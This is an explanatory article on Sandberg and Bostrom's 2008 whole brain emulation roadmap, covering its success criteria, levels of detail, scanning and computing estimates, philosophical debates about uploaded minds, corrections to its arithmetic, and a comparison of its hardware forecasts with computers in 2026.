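# Sandberg and Bostrom's "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008)

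## What did the report set out to do, and what would count as emulating a brain?

Whole brain emulation, or WBE, is a hypothetical technology for running a brain as software. It would involve scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The idea has long been known in science fiction as "uploading". In their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out how much biological detail the model must contain, what microscopes and computers that detail would require, and when the hardware might become affordable. Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience, and Bostrom is a philosopher. At the time, both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that Bostrom had founded.

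The report grew out of a workshop the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Its acknowledgements list thirteen participants. John Fiala and Kenneth Hayworth knew the electron microscopy of brain tissue, and Randal Koene came from computational neuroscience. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, had written a technical analysis of the problem in 1989, and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing about the economics of copyable minds since 1994. Bruce McCormick, who had developed a microscope that slices and images brain tissue in one pass, died later in 2007, and the report is dedicated to him. Sandberg and Bostrom assembled the report from a white paper circulated among the participants and additions the participants suggested before, during and after the meeting. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that Koene co-founded, describes the result as a compilation of participants' articles with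 Sandberg and Bostrom as editors, but the title page names the two as authors. The think tank IEET (2008), which Bostrom chaired, announced the publication on 29 October.

Sandberg and Bostrom call their text "only a first draft", but argue that it was worth writing because weak methods are better than none when the stakes may be extremely high. The organisers of a follow-up meeting in 2023 knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since 2008 (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023).

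To keep speculation in check, Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. His blog post *Falsifiable design* (2007) starts from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe a device well enough for another engineer to build it. Nobody can meet that requirement for a technology decades away, so Szabo proposed a looser one. The description must be good enough to launch a series of experiments that would either lead to a working device or show that the design probably cannot work. Designers should also map their uncertainties, and a design that nobody can test counts as "entertaining science fiction". This standard explains much of the report's layout. Sandberg and Bostrom give their assumptions names, and they rate how likely each neglected feature of the brain, from glial cells to quantum effects, is to matter.

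### Copying without understanding

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory did to stored bits, so that old programs run on a new machine. It leaves out the currents in the circuits because they make no difference to the programs. But what an emulator can leave out depends on its purpose. Reproducing an analogue video effect, for example, might well require a detailed model of the electronics.

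Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that has only some of a system's properties and "emulation" for one that has all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of cause and effect. A footnote defines both terms more strictly. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes under inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the matching outputs cannot be an accident of how G turns states into outputs.

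Taken strictly, this definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would still diverge from the original brain, but no more than the original might have diverged under slightly different noise.

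Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar point about recording everything a person sees and does. A lifetime's record comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, distributed among 10²² possible connections.

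A model of this kind requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of how the brain produces thought. Suppose that synchronised oscillations bind separate perceptions into one. If those oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate too, whether or not the programmers know what the oscillations are for. Sandberg (2013), in the later chapter *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Sandberg and Bostrom concede in the 2008 report, however, that researchers need some theory to know which data to collect, and some understanding of higher brain function to tell whether the copy works.

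### Criteria of success and levels of detail

The report uses two numbered scales and the word "level" for both. The success criteria measure how much has been achieved, from a list of parts up to the survival of a person. The levels of detail measure how finely the model divides the brain. To avoid confusion, "criterion" here refers to achievement and "level" to detail.

| Criterion | Name | What success requires |
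|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all components of a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | An entry for every component of one brain, linking the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
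| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

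Criteria 1a to 2 are milestones that fall short of emulation. Criterion 5 is the first that concerns a particular individual, and it can be tested fairly directly in animals by training one, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. In the limiting case of 6a, people who know the original could not tell its answers from the emulation's. Sandberg and Bostrom include 6a, 6b and 6c for completeness but set them aside as poorly understood. They also warn that the relations among these three are unclear, so a project would not necessarily meet them in numerical order.

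Fiala introduced the scale of detail at the workshop, and the authors adapted it.

| Level | Model | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of single neurons and the changing state of synapses |
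| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
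| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most of the report concerns levels 4, 5 and 6. A typical level 4 model treats a neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and sends out a pulse, or spike, when the sum passes a threshold. A level 5 model divides each neuron into compartments small enough to have one voltage throughout, and treats each compartment as an electrical circuit in which the membrane is a capacitor and the ion channels are variable resistors. This detail may be necessary because a neuron's branches combine signals nonlinearly, so part of one cell can act like a small network. Level 6 adds chemistry. Neuromodulators, the substances that alter how neurons respond, can switch a network from one firing pattern to another, and around 200 chemical species are involved in the synaptic changes that underlie learning.

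Models further down the table require less understanding of how the brain works but more data and computing power. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builder must understand what whole brain regions compute, which nobody does. A molecular model relies on well-understood physics, but it needs vast quantities of simple data and very powerful computers.

Estimates in an informal poll at the workshop clustered at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, though a mature technology could mostly use levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing an individual, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably requires level 6 or finer. The poll deserves modest weight because it records the opinions of a small invited group that included an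 economist and several philosophers, and Sandberg and Bostrom give no count of votes. They nevertheless built the report around its result, while allowing that finer levels might prove necessary. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed how much detail is necessary among the field's central unresolved questions.

### Scale separation and the other assumptions

All of this assumes that a brain can be modelled at a coarser level than its atoms. The report says this is possible when there is scale separation, meaning that large, slow processes depend on small, fast ones only through a few summary quantities. In a laser, many atoms interact with an oscillating field, but the equations for how the beam's modes grow and decay do not include individual atoms. Turbulence in a fluid is the standard counterexample, because small eddies keep affecting large ones, and nobody can predict the large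 flow without computing the small one as well.

No one knows yet which of these a brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes can have large effects. That alone does not rule out scale separation, because brains are noisy and an emulation only has to behave as the original might have behaved. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a usable cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or at the level where concentrations can stand in for individual molecules. They think a cut-off at cortical minicolumns, clusters of about a hundred neurons, is less likely.

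Emulation fails without a cut-off because processes below the model's finest scale would keep affecting the brain's activity, and the model could not reproduce their effects. The model might still imitate some brain activity, but its internal causes would no longer match the brain's, so it would by definition be a simulation. A cut-off at the scale of atoms would satisfy the assumption in principle, but the emulation would take too much computing to be practical.

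Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have since attacked this assumption. In a paper of 17 December 2025, covered in SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, they reject the picture of the brain's computation as a program that can be separated from its hardware. According to Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they hold that the brain's processing is "scale-inseparable" because brains evolved to save energy by using every scale in the computation. Their argument is theoretical, and to defeat emulation at criteria 3 to 5, they would need to show that leaving out the fine detail changes behaviour by more than the brain's noise already does.

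The report makes three other assumptions. Computability means that a digital computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. People often object that brains are analogue. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a modest number of bits can store a continuous signal with a rounding error below the noise of real synapses, since M bits give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit. They rate quantum computation in the brain "very unlikely", partly because the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that quantum states there decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons act. Component tractability means that scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them, and simulation tractability means that someone can build a computer to run the whole simulation.

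Brain-centredness is the assumption that the model needs to include the brain but only some of the body. The spinal cord also learns, however, so an emulation without the original's cord might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a project to include the cord, since its approximately 13.5 million neurons would add almost nothing to the work.

### Consciousness and personal identity

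Sandberg and Bostrom argue that no criterion up to and including 6a depends on strong metaphysical claims. Criterion 6b does, because it assumes multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. Most people who accept this for computers are functionalists. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* defines functionalism as the view that consciousness depends on a system's functional or computational properties and not on its material.

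The philosopher David Chalmers has the best-known argument for that conclusion. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he considers surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The patient's behaviour never changes, including what the patient says about how things feel. If the final, all-silicon brain has no experience, then experience either vanished at a single swap or faded along the way. If it vanished, replacing one neuron was enough to end all experience. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the patient reasoned normally and sincerely described a vivid red while having only the faintest experience. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that experience would most likely persist. The argument assumes perfect replacements, so it applies to an emulation only if the model captures everything that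 matters to the brain's function.

John Searle denied the conclusion. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, which *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* recounts, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages correctly by looking up the replies, so correct answers do not prove understanding. A defender of emulation will object that an emulation copies the inside of the brain as well as its answers. Searle anticipated this objection in 1980. He imagined a man operating water pipes laid out like the synapses of a Chinese speaker, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, he also argued that conscious experience would slowly disappear during gradual replacement. His case depends on the claim that brains have causal powers that a formal copy lacks, but he never identified those powers. *Can artificial systems become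 conscious?* replies that a physical difference between a simulated and a biological process does not by itself show that biology is necessary.

Integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the information that a system's parts generate together, beyond what they generate separately. This depends on how the physical components act on one another. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch hold that a computer simulating the biophysics of the relevant neurons and synapses would lack consciousness even if the simulation were flawless. The reason given in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) is that a conventional computer probably divides into many small causal units, whatever software it runs. The same paper allows that a silicon brain would be conscious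 if its physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's, which leaves room for conscious emulation on chips wired like neurons.

Critics answer with the "unfolding argument". Any network with feedback loops has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs over a finite time. According to integrated information theory, only the first is conscious, but both would give the same reports about their experience, so no experiment that relies on such reports could confirm the theory. This problem also undercuts the 2008 report's claim that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. Tononi and Koch would expect a good emulation to talk and act like its original, so its insistence that it was conscious would not settle the dispute with them.

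Criterion 6c raises a separate problem, because software can be copied. Two emulations made from one scan are distinct from each other, so they cannot both be the person who was scanned. Chalmers presents arguments for and against survival, both with close parallels in older puzzles about teletransportation. The pessimistic argument is that if a scan leaves the original unharmed, the emulation is clearly someone else, and killing the original could hardly make it the same person. The optimistic argument is that someone who replaces one per cent of their brain with hardware each month seems to survive every month, and so survives the whole process. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, philosophers who replied to Chalmers in 2012, doubt that a scanned person would live on in the copy. They argue that a persisting object normally follows a continuous path through space, whereas in scanning the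 brain stays where it is and only information travels.

That objection seems to favour gradual replacement over scanning. Some defenders of scanning respond that replacing every neuron at once is no different in principle from scanning and copying, and that replacing them slowly is no different from replacing them at once. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which a series of small physical changes turns one person into a clearly different person, so slowness cannot guarantee survival. Unbroken brain activity does not seem to be essential to survival, because people have recovered, as themselves, from cold-water drownings in which it stopped for a time. These recoveries do not answer Corabi and Schneider, since the drowned person keeps the same brain.

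Parfit thought that psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character, is what matters, rather than identity. A person could have this continuity with two successors at once. The wording of 6c is compatible with his view, since an emulation may qualify either as numerically the same person or as a "surviving continuer". In practice, the report counts an emulation as a success if someone about to be scanned could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own. People who work in biostasis, the preservation of the dead for possible revival, already face that choice, and they gave their views on emulation as a revival option for themselves in the survey *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025).

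If Searle is right, an emulation can't meet criterion 6b, or 6c either if a person must be conscious. If Tononi and Koch are right, the same is true of emulations on ordinary computers. If only Corabi and Schneider are right, an emulation might meet 6b but not 6c, and would then be a new conscious person with someone else's memories. None of these objections applies to criteria 1a to 6a. An emulation without consciousness could still reproduce a particular person's brain activity and do that person's job, which is all that Hanson's economic argument requires.

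## What did it calculate that an emulation would need, and by when?

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three stages: scanning a brain, turning the images into a working model, and running the model. They compare each stage with the technology of 2008, and they also estimate when computers would be powerful enough to run the model.

### Scanning

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to come from preserved brains, because no method of imaging living brains comes close to the necessary resolution. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, so a scan needs a resolution of about 5 nanometres to follow them. Magnetic resonance imaging of living tissue cannot resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, a limit over a thousand times coarser, because water molecules drift during the exposure. Each heartbeat also moves the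 brain, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats. X-rays strong enough to show the detail would damage the cells, and ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 0.2 micrometres.

Electron microscopes could already resolve 5 nanometres, but only at the surface of a sample or through a very thin slice. Scanning a brain this way therefore requires preserving it, embedding it in plastic and slicing it. The workshop's participants settled on voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5×5×50 nanometres, where 50 is the thickness of a slice.

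Some microscopes image the top layer of a block of tissue, then shave that layer off, destroying it. Researchers can image each layer only once, so they must record all of it at full resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom saw more promise in ATLUM, a Harvard prototype that Hayworth had helped develop. It turns the block on a lathe, peels off slices and collects them on a long tape. Staining the slices makes imaging about ten times faster, and researchers can survey them coarsely before returning to the parts that matter.

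The roadmap compares the two approaches on 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex, or 8×10¹⁵ voxels. Destructive imaging at 100,000 voxels a second would take roughly 2,000 years. Imaging the whole ATLUM tape would take about 200 years, but someone tracing a single circuit might need only a thousandth of the volume at full resolution and could finish in months.

For a whole human brain, the calculation runs as follows:

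- A volume of 1.4 litres divided by 1,250 cubic nanometres per voxel gives about 1.1×10²¹ voxels. (The report also prints 1.4×10²¹ in one place, apparently by mistake.)
- If only a tenth of the brain needs the finest imaging, 1.1×10²⁰ voxels remain.
- A thousand microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams recording a million voxels a second, would together record 10¹² voxels a second.
- The job would take 1.1×10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years.

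These assumptions are generous. Thousand-beam microscopes were still in development, though Sandberg and Bostrom thought they could be built within ten years because chipmakers wanted similar machines for drawing circuits. Cutting the slices would take another thousand machines 3.5 years, with each working ten times faster than the prototype. The largest piece ATLUM had sliced was 0.1 cubic millimetres, about one fourteen-millionth of a brain. If the whole brain needed the finest imaging, the same microscopes would take 35 years.

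### Interpreting the images

Software must then align the slices, repair gaps, trace every cell membrane, find the synapses and sort the cells into types. In 2008 people did most of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A brain contains 1.4×10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so one person working nonstop would need at least 160 billion years.

Sandberg and Bostrom were fairly relaxed about automating the tracing, since computers can process small blocks of tissue in parallel. They were more worried about storage. One estimate for a complete set of images, at slightly finer resolution, was a billion terabytes even after compression. They suggested extracting the structure during the scan and discarding the images.

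Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the "hardest and currently least understood issue" was working out from an image what a neuron or synapse does. A model needs to include how strongly each synapse acts, which chemical it releases, how it changes with use, and which ion channels sit in each stretch of membrane, but an electron micrograph mainly shows shapes. Shape can help show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target: those with a thick dark band on the receiving side mostly excite it, while those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Strength is harder to infer. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, and they look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. A project could therefore trace every membrane correctly and still build a model that behaves wrongly.

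One possible remedy was array tomography, which captures both the chemistry and the structure of the same tissue. Researchers stain slices with fluorescent antibodies, photograph them, wash out the stain and repeat with another, then image the slices with an electron microscope. Another was to infer a neuron's electrical properties from its gene activity, which correlates with some ion channels. Modellers had also found that different mixtures of channels can produce the same firing, but the mixtures that worked were isolated from one another, so rough values for each channel would probably fail.

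Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a test in which researchers would scan a piece of nervous system whose workings they already knew and see whether they could recover those workings from the images alone.

### Running the model

The computation needed to simulate a neuron varies enormously with the model. The roadmap bases its figures on *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), which counts the arithmetic operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The integrate-and-fire model, the simple threshold neuron of level 4, needs about 5. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, whose four equations follow the membrane voltage and the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, needs about 1,200, at 120 for each 0.1-millisecond step.

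The integrate-and-fire model needs little computation, but it is also crude. Izhikevich listed 20 firing patterns found in real neurons and judged that integrate-and-fire reproduces so few of them that it "should be avoided by all means" unless the aim is mathematical proof. His own two-variable model reproduces all 20 with 13 operations. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) list his claims about how much computation the models need relative to one another among statements that had been widely accepted for more than a decade. But his counts depend on using the simplest numerical method and on the time step he chose for each model, so the ranking could change in work that demands more accuracy.

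All these figures are for a neuron modeled as a single point. Dividing it into 10,000 electrical compartments multiplies the arithmetic by about 10,000, so a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron divided this way needs over two million times as much arithmetic as a single-point integrate-and-fire neuron.

Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran the largest Hodgkin-Huxley network that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, using an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer in 2006. It had 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, and it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. In 2007, the IBM researcher Modha reported a network with more synapses but simpler neurons. Its 55 million single-compartment cells and 442 billion synapses, about the scale of a rat's cortex, fitted into 8 terabytes of memory. That is roughly 18 bytes per synapse, which suggests that the roadmap's allowance of 8 bytes per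 synapse for a spiking network was low but of the right order. Neither simulation emulated an animal, because models at the time drew the differences between neurons from random distributions rather than from scans.

### Which complications matter

Real brains do many things that these models leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom rated how likely an emulation is to need each feature and how much trouble it would cause.

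| Likelihood of being needed | Feature | Trouble if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term changes in synapses; undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators; undiscovered ion channels | Minor |
| Likely | Spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Volume transmission; body chemistry; new neurons and remodelled connections | Medium |
| Possible | Glial cells | Minor |
| Possible | Electrical effects of neurons on their neighbours | Medium |
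| Very unlikely | Brain activity at the moment of scanning; quantum computation; analogue computation | Profound |
| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |

Volume transmission is signalling by chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells. Dopamine from a single synapse may be detectable 20 micrometres away. An emulation that included volume transmission would need a model of diffusion, but the scan would supply the shapes of the spaces between cells. Glial cells, traditionally seen as support for neurons, can also excite and inhibit them. Including glial cells in the same detail as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold, but it would add much less computing because their signals change over seconds rather than milliseconds.

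The "minor" rating for neuromodulators is questionable. Scientists knew of more than 200, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that about 50 transmitters remained undiscovered, based on receptors with no known partner. Measuring how a chemical alters each kind of neuron is harder than adding it to a program, and elsewhere they call modelling these interactions "a sizeable challenge".

Sandberg and Bostrom gave every feature that they thought might make the plan unworkable their lowest rating for likelihood of being needed. One was quantum computation. If the microtubules (protein tubes) inside each cell worked as a quantum computer, an emulation would need 10¹¹ linked machines of 130,000 quantum bits each. They had physical reasons for dismissing this, but they describe all the ratings as informal estimates. The rating for brain activity assumes that it is acceptable to lose memories of the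 time just before the scan, which a scan of structure alone would probably erase.

### From worm to human

The roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers find out how much detail is necessary, show that they can deduce function from scans, and build an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model. They might try it on a retina or a small piece of visual cortex. In the second, they scale it up through a series of animals:

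1. A very simple animal such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.
2. A snail or insect that can learn, to test whether trained responses survive.
3. A mouse or rat, to show that the method works on a mammalian brain.
4. A larger mammal, to study how well memory and individuality survive and whether the process is safe.
5. A human.

The worm C. elegans shows why interpretation matters so much. Biologists published its complete wiring diagram in 1986, but more than twenty years later they still lacked detailed recordings of how its tiny neurons behave. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation in 2008.

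Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning facilities were the factors most likely to limit large emulations. If computing power were the last obstacle, emulations of increasingly complex animals would give society some warning. If scanning or interpretation were last, computers would already be fast enough, and a project might go from simple animals to humans quite suddenly.

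### Storage, computing power and dates

The processing estimates measure speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS, and multiply three numbers:

FLOPS = entities × operations per entity per step × steps per second

A spiking network (level 4) has 10¹⁵ synapses, each needing 10 operations a thousand times a second. An electrophysiological model (level 5) has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations ten thousand times a second. Its time steps are shorter because ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Storage is the number of stored items multiplied by the bytes each requires. The table gives the report's printed results, with the earliest year in which $1 million would supposedly buy the hardware.

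| Level | Storage (terabytes) | Year, storage | Factors for computing | Printed FLOPS | Year, commodity | Year, supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10, single molecules | 3.1×10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

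These figures don't include simulating the body and its surroundings, since a convincing virtual world would need only several hundred trillion FLOPS. They are for an emulation that runs at the speed of a living brain. One that ran a thousand times slower would need a thousandth of the processing power but the same amount of memory.

To turn FLOPS into years, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the price of computing. They measured progress by "decade time", the number of years a technology takes to improve tenfold. For memory per dollar it was 4.8 years. For processing they used two trends, giving these formulas for the millions of FLOPS (MFLOPS) that a dollar buys in year *t*:

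- Commodity computers: 2.33 × 10^(0.88(*t* − 2007)/5.6)
- Supercomputers: 10.26 × 10^((*t* − 2008)/3.7)

The commodity formula is based on decades of prices for ordinary machines. Instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown more slowly, so the formula includes a factor of 0.88, which lengthens the time for a tenfold increase to 6.4 years. The supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that delivered about 10¹⁵ FLOPS for about $100 million.

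The supercomputer trend has a weaker basis. Its figure of a tenfold increase every 3.7 years comes from a list of the world's 500 fastest machines, which records speed but not price. Those machines got faster partly because each generation had more processors, which cost more. Using the same rate for speed per dollar assumes that the price of a top machine stays flat.

From these estimates Sandberg and Bostrom drew the "rough conclusion" that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 is enough, with emulation of simple mammals possible one or two decades earlier. A mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, so the estimated dates for emulating one are 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the commodity trend. The conclusion covers only hardware, and they offered no comparable forecast of when anyone would learn to read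 a synapse's strength from a scan.

### Checking the arithmetic

The storage figures multiply out correctly and the commodity dates match their formula, but the rest of the processing table contains three discrepancies. The corrections below are new calculations from the roadmap's factors and formulas, not published errata.

At level 4, 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ is 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸.

The printed total for level 5, 10²² FLOPS, seems ten times too high. The table lists 10³ operations per millisecond, in line with the 1,200 that Izhikevich counted, and that figure already covers ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Multiplying it by 10⁴ steps per second counts those ten steps twice. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds per second instead gives about 10²¹. An appendix errs in the opposite direction by treating the 1,200 operations as enough for a full second, which gives 1.2×10¹⁸. As a rough check, the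 Blue Gene simulation's nominal computing capacity, multiplied by its running time and scaled up to 10¹⁵ synapses, implies about 6×10²¹ FLOPS for real-time operation. Real programs waste some of a machine's capacity, so the printed 10²² may still be close to what a project would have to buy, despite the apparent error in its derivation.

The largest discrepancy is in the supercomputer budget. The column is headed $1 million, but the formula produces the listed dates only with about $100 million, roughly the price of Roadrunner. With $1 million, every date would be about seven years later.

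| Level and demand | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as printed (10¹⁸) | 2042 | 2026 | 2019 |
| 4, corrected (10¹⁹) | 2049 | 2030 | 2022 |
| 5, as printed (10²²) | 2068 | 2041 | 2033 |
| 5, corrected (10²¹) | 2061 | 2037 | 2030 |
| 6, as printed (10²⁵) | 2087 | 2052 | 2044 |

The same mistake affects a note under the report's table, which subtracts 11.1 years for a "Manhattan project" spending $1 billion. That adjustment is right for a baseline budget of $1 million, but not for one of $100 million. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed date for level 5 gives 2022, whereas the formula gives 2030.

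The mid-century conclusion still holds on the supercomputer trend after these corrections. On the commodity trend, it never held for $1 million, and a $1 billion budget does not meet the printed level 5 demand until 2049. The assumed rate of progress affects the dates far more than any of the errors. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the 5.6 years in the commodity formula, which puts the $1 million date for level 5 between 2045 and 2102.

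## How have its projections and assumptions held up?

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of when hardware would be sufficient for whole brain emulation depended mainly on which of two trends in the price of computing would continue. Eighteen years later, the slower trend, for commodity computers, has proved much more accurate.

### Computing power and memory

Their faster trend came from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The current leader is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which TOP500 (2026) listed in June at 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOPS in double precision (arithmetic on 64-bit numbers). It kept first place in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). By the 2008 supercomputer formula, $100 million should now buy about 7.5×10¹⁹ FLOPS, 34 times LineShine's speed.

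In 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS, at a cost of about $600 million. The 2008 table had projected that speed for 2019, in effect for $100 million. El Capitan also cost about $600 million and ran at 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOPS when it entered the list at number one in 2024. Between Roadrunner in 2008 and El Capitan, speed per dollar rose tenfold about every 6.5 years. The roadmap's supercomputer formula used 3.7 years for a tenfold rise, and its commodity formula used 6.4.

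AI chips complicate the comparison because their speed depends heavily on numerical precision. Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, sold for roughly $40,000, so $1 million would buy about 25 of them, not counting the servers that house them.

| What $1 million buys | FLOPS |
|---|---|
| 2008 commodity formula, for 2026 | 2.3×10¹⁵ |
| 2008 supercomputer formula, for 2026 | 7.5×10¹⁷ |
| A proportional share of El Capitan | 2.9×10¹⁵ |
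| 25 B200 chips, 64-bit peak | 9×10¹⁴ |
| 25 B200 chips, 16-bit peak | 6×10¹⁶ |

AI chips fall somewhat short of the roadmap's forecast for commodity hardware at 64-bit precision but exceed it about 25-fold at 16-bit, so by the 16-bit measure Sandberg and Bostrom were too cautious. However, simulating a neuron means adding very small changes to a voltage thousands of times a second, and 16-bit rounding can erase those changes. Much of the chips' advantage may therefore be unusable for emulation.

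If the trend from Roadrunner to El Capitan continues, the 10²² FLOPS printed in the report for level 5 will cost $100 million in the mid-2050s and $1 million in the late 2060s. With the corrected requirement of 10²¹ FLOPS, the $100 million date moves to the late 2040s. Emulation "before mid-century" is therefore still possible, but only if the project has a large budget or needs less computing power than the report printed.

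Memory has fallen further short of the forecast. The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking network in 2019. Ordinary RAM cost about $3 a gigabyte that year, so 8,000 terabytes would have cost about $24 million, and a shortage caused by AI data centres has since pushed prices up. Hard disks were cheap enough to meet the forecast, but they are too slow for a simulation that needs to access its data every millisecond.

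The roadmap's estimate of what a spiking network needs has held up better than its price projections. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online edition of their review, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The processing figure equals the corrected level 4 demand, and the memory figure is below the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed. LineShine has about a fifth of the necessary speed. Teams with large clusters of graphics chips have already run networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the hardware constraints at mammalian scale are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, not processing power.

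### Mapping brains

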